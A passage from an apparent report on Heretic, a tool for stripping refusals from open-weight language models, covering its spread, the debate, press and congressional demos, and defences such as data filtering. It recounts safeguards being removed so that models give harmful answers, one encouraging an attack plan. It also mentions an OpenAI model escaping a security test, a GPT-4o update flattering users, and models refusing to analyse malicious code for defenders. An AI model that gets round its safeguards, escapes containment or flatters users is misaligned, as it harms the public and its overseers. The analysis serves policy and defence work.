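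The stronger objection is that an owner's rights normally stop where other people get hurt. People may do as they like with their own cars within limits that protect others on the road, and "always" leaves no room for such limits. Defenders of owner control can answer that the law should punish the harmful act and leave the software alone. One Hacker News user, EagnaIonat, thought removing the safeguards would even make responsibility clearer, because whoever removed them would plainly be at fault for any harm they then caused with the model.

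That answer is adequate for most private use, where a refusal protects nobody but the user. It is less adequate for the rare harm so large that punishment comes too late. It also barely addresses publishing modified models for strangers, most of whom will never have decided which refusals to remove. For ordinary use by an adult who has an awkward question, it is still probably Weidmann's best argument, and it doesn't depend on a theory of censorship or a forecast of who will hold power.

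### How many people used Heretic

Most of the figures for Heretic's popularity come from Weidmann. In February 2026, posting as -p-e-w-, he counted more than 1,300 published models, which he said was over a third of all abliterated models ever published. AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026) repeated his totals in early May. Later that month, Weidmann gave the Financial Times a higher count of models.

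| Date | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over 1,300 models made with Heretic | Weidmann |
| Early May 2026 | 20,000 GitHub stars, 13 million model downloads | Weidmann |
| Late May 2026 | Over 3,500 models made with Heretic, 13 million downloads | Weidmann |
| Late May 2026 | Over 6,000 abliterated models of all kinds, against about 600 in 2024 | Hugging Face listings, as NPR reported |
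| November 2026 | About 44,000 GitHub stars | GitHub |

Heretic would account for more than half of the abliterated models on Hugging Face if the two late-May counts covered the same kind of thing, but they may not. Weidmann's February figure included quants, which are compressed copies of a model, so one edited model could appear several times. Download counts don't measure the number of users either, since one person can download many models and try each once, and starring a project on GitHub only bookmarks it.

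The general scale is not in much doubt, however. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, also found thousands of altered models with millions of downloads. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI security and has its own reasons to stress the problem, but they are quite different from Weidmann's. It is much harder to find out what people do with the models, because the models run on private computers and the developers cannot see the requests.

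### Praise, complaints and an argument over the test requests

Weidmann announced his releases on r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum for people who run models at home, to an audience that largely shared his aims. He quoted some of the praise on the project's page. One user had been sceptical until a Heretic version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave long, well-formatted answers on sensitive topics. Another called it the best uncensored model they had tried and said it kept its intelligence. Weidmann picked these comments himself, so they are not evidence of how many users felt the same way.

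Users also complained that they could not reproduce other people's results. Version 1.3 addressed this in May 2026 by letting anyone who published a modified model include a full record of how they had made it, so that others could rebuild an identical copy. By then, Weidmann had accused an unnamed competitor of running a plagiarised copy of Heretic, and had said that some rival tools hid the same technique behind jargon and junk code.

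The Hacker News discussion of November 2025 was more divided. Much of it concerned the set of harmful requests that Heretic uses by default. The developer mlabonne, who made one of the Gemma versions in Weidmann's comparison, had published the set, which includes requests about child abuse and suicide as well as hacking and fraud. After reading it, one commenter, rcpt, doubted that Weidmann's work defended intellectual diversity. Another, alwa, found the requests "just repulsive and antisocial" and thought that cancelling a model's values was a good way to provoke heavy-handed regulation.

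grafmax defended Heretic, replying that critics were confusing the content of the requests with their purpose, which is to locate refusals so the program can remove them. That fairly explains why the set exists, but an edit tuned on these requests still removes refusals that nearly everyone would want to keep. felipeerias pointed out that some people will use a tool that unlocks harmful information to get that information.

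RobotToaster noticed that the set lists a request for a tool to get round government censorship and surveillance as harmful. Plenty of people would call such a tool a public service. This helps Weidmann's case, because even a set of requests meant to be obviously harmful contains a contested political judgement.

Another dispute was whether Heretic affects political refusals at all. According to will_occam, it makes a model willing to outline a terrorist attack but leaves political censorship unchanged, since the test requests are about crimes. halJordan replied that all refusals run through a single direction, so breaking the strongest ones breaks the weaker ones too. Later work on refusal directions makes that less certain than halJordan suggested. Neither of them offered a test on political questions, which could have settled the matter.

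In a separate exchange, rcpt pointed out that bias and censorship are different problems. Users had complained about Grok's politics, and about a version of ChatGPT that would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. Declining to write the Trump poem is a refusal, which an edit like Heretic's could in principle remove if the model's weights were public. But Heretic looks for refusals, so it would find nothing to remove in a model that answers every question with a slant. Many of the thread's examples came from ChatGPT and Gemini, so the anger that led people to welcome Heretic was often about products it could not change.

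Majromax criticized the set of requests for repeating the same topics with slightly different wording. A search for "insider" returned 12 requests among those used to find the edit and six among those used to test it. Heretic might therefore learn to remove very specific refusals and miss the rest. Young's later results on new requests are consistent with this.

### After Weidmann

In writing about threats to the Heretic Project, Weidmann counted himself among its weak points. He put its "bus factor", the number of people whose loss would halt a project, at one because only he could approve changes to the code. He eventually wanted to share the work among several maintainers, but worried that this would make quality harder to maintain and security more complicated.

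When Weidmann stopped work, Vinay Umrethe, a long-standing contributor, took over the project. According to AutoKaam, Umrethe had written most of the code that lets people rebuild each other's models, which took several weeks and more than 250 review comments. Development continues in Umrethe's repository.

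## What does Heretic show about safeguards on open-weight models?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals, and Heretic made this quick for people with little expertise. The added danger depends on what the model can do and what people could already do without it. Public demonstrations have mostly shown only that modified models answer, not whether the answers help anyone.

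### The Financial Times test

On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times published the results of tests it had run with Alice, Schwartz's AI security company. According to The Irish Times, which reprinted the article, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Modified models in the tests answered requests about biological weapons, a chemical attack, malware, credit card theft and the sexual abuse of children.

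The newspaper did not report whether the answers were accurate or more useful than what a person could find elsewhere. One question to the edited Llama was about a toxicity figure, the kind of fact found in reference works on poisons. Accuracy matters less for the stories about child abuse, because the text itself is harmful. The article also gave no refusal rate, so its ten-minute edit can't be compared with the edits Young measured.

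The clearest change is that more people can now remove a model's safeguards. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safety features used to take a more informed and persistent person. Schwartz told NPR, as Michigan Public reported, that the job once took a senior data scientist and now takes internet access and a laptop costing about $400.

### How the companies responded

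Alice did not tell Google, Meta or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before release. GitHub, which hosted Heretic's code, left it up. The company said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers.

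Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta tests what its open models can do before releasing them, and holds back any version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. That policy gives real protection only if Meta does not count mitigations that a downloader can remove, such as refusals.

Also in May, a service provider acting for Meta emailed the Heretic Project a legal notice about its Llama derivatives. The project removed the derivatives from every repository it controlled. Techyon and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* both summarise the project's statement without giving Meta's legal grounds, so readers can learn little from the episode about whether a developer can lawfully forbid this kind of edit.

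Weidmann wrote the statement as a mock recantation and signed it "Chief Heretic". According to AI-RADAR, he sarcastically noted that Llama was among the 200 best language models, behind only 168 others from 23 competitors, and pointed out that Meta itself faced lawsuits over how it had made Llama. He promised to work towards AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity".

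The statement also announced a copy of Heretic's code on Codeberg, a German host, and work on keeping the models available without relying on any one provider. In his GitHub post, the Heretic Project's founder rated access to models as one of the project's weakest points. Nearly all of them were on Hugging Face, though users had uploaded a few to ModelScope in China. The program is much easier to preserve because each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, smaller than a typical phone photo. Heretic would therefore be unlikely to disappear if a host deleted it.

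### What lawmakers saw

On 22 April 2026, a month before the Financial Times article, NCITE, the counterterrorism consortium where Hunter works, let House members try modified models at a closed briefing. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, reported that NCITE had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said a model had answered his question about a violent crime in under three seconds. Another Republican, Gabe Evans, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

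A fast answer may still be wrong, and correct instructions for a nuclear weapon would be of little use to someone without the material to build one. The briefing included no test of whether the answers were correct or usable. NCITE sensibly withheld the names of the models, but this means no one else can check how capable they were.

NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations. NCITE (2026) described how a congressional staffer obtained a plan for a terrorist attack, then asked whether to go ahead, and the model replied, "Yes, you should." This supports Hunter's worry about encouragement more than the worry about information, since a model can encourage someone without having any useful information. NCITE also described abliterated models as having no guardrails, which overstates the typical case. Young's 42 modified models still refused about a third of harmful requests, although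 models with the best edits by other people refused almost none.

Official action after the April briefing mostly concerned other problems. On 29 April, two House committees began investigating Chinese models, including open-weight ones, according to *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, which no developer can do to copies that other people have downloaded.

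The Trump administration introduced a voluntary government safety check for new models in August and exempted every open-source model. Wright (2026) pointed out in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that no other federal policy required developers to build specific safeguards into their models.

### Does easy removal make a release more dangerous?

Anthropic, which sells closed models, made the most detailed case that it does. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 is also good at hacking. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it produced 50 working exploits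 in 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders because of this ability, produced 56.

Anthropic gains commercially if people distrust open models, but its main worry does not depend on its own tests. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

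The delay before open models match closed ones is also getting shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, reached similar figures. It rated the June release about level with a closed model from December in general ability and with one from February in hacking. By October, the eight highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, with open ones a few months behind, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

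A head start of a few months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Refusals on an open model cannot give defenders that time, because an attacker can remove the refusals on the day of release.

Defenders of open models reply that refusals were never much of a barrier. People removed them by retraining models before Heretic existed, and they trick closed chatbots with prompts. Nickel mentions hackers backed by Beijing who used Claude in an attack, and a suspected gunman in Florida who allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. These defenders judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

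Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, applied this reasoning to GLM-5.3. More than a month after its release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco recounts that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that a ban would work. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, he told Hall that restricting American developers probably wouldn't stop malicious people from getting similar models elsewhere.

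Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but refusals may still have value. They may stop someone impulsive or incompetent even if a skilled criminal can get around them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is another matter. Comparing a new model with existing tools can also mislead when those tools include an open model released last month, because ten releases might each add only a little risk but add a lot together.

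Some researchers want developers to judge each release as if the model's refusals were absent, which would avoid much of this argument. Casper and colleagues call for tests in which evaluators tamper with a model and then measure what it can do. The International AI Safety Report also recommends evaluating a model's potential for harm before release. Heretic changes little if a model is acceptably safe after tampering, but if the model is safe only while it refuses, the developer should assume that someone will soon remove that protection.

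This is the most convincing proposal, because a developer can act on it without predicting how many people will use a tool like Heretic. But it is demanding, because a developer who tests only the model could underestimate what people will later do with it. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can let it run code or read files.

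### Misuse and legitimate use

The evidence of misuse is thin. Michigan Public reported that someone in a chat room supporting Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. It also reported that someone recommended Heretic to a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI help with scam calls. Neither report shows that a modified model gave useful help or that a crime followed.

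The best-documented harm from modified open-weight models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Heretic edits language models and had no part in this. But the use of these image generators does show that offenders will adopt modified models when the output is itself what they want and they need no further skill or material.

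The lack of known attacks is only modestly reassuring, because investigators may never learn that an attacker used a modified model. The situation could change fastest in hacking, since the newest open models can already write working exploits.

The evidence for the benefits is also anecdotal, although some of it is quite strong. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. This is a good example of a refusal obstructing the people it should protect, but it is weaker evidence for Heretic because Hall does not describe the Chinese model as modified.

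Foerster added that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. NCITE's briefings to Congress were also a legitimate use of abliterated models, since it could hardly have shown what the models do without running some.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells AI that "doesn't say no" and advertises it for offensive hacking and security testing. Wright suggests that the company is targeting developers annoyed by excessive refusals, such as those who complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 declined harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. A company spokesperson said that its models still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

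### Defences that might survive editing

Since abliteration cannot add knowledge, one defence is to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents related to biological threats out of a model's training data. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that such filtering can significantly reduce what a model knows about the subject, and that O'Brien's version used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. However, it also discarded many harmless documents.

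Filtering does not always work. OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss models, and Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found one form of it ineffective in those models. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much they filtered. In the studies so far, removing a whole field of science seems to protect a model more durably than removing a niche topic. Filtering aimed at a simple tendency, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, does not last in the same way.

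Ethayarajh raised a different doubt, telling the Financial Times that a model trained without any dangerous material might not recognize when someone was using it for malicious purposes. Hacking poses an even harder problem, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Filtering would therefore have defeated one purpose of the model.

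Shairah and colleagues (2025) proposed another approach, which is to make refusals harder to remove by training models to give longer ones that discuss the topic and explain the reason for declining. This is meant to spread refusal more widely through the model, so that erasing one direction no longer removes it. Young's results suggest caution about any defence against a single method, since Olmo-3.1-32B largely resisted direction-based edits but not ARA, Weidmann's newer method. Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining can also undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removal require a lot of resources.

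Developers can also release a model in stages, which gives defenders time to prepare but adds no lasting protection to the weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can try to edit away the refusals. Abliteration began selling its version on 31 August, days after the two weeks were due to end.

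The remaining safeguard is moderation by the sites that host models. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for either. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar marketing still available in November, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had treated them differently. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that Heretic simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

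A host could reasonably remove only models that people advertise for crime and keep general-purpose edits. This would make the removed models harder for casual users to find, but it would not affect copies on private computers or other sites. Casper and colleagues list tracing modified models and monitoring their use as unsolved problems, along with reliable resistance to tampering and filtering that works across languages and larger models. Without better tracing, neither hosts nor researchers can tell how much harm a removal prevents.
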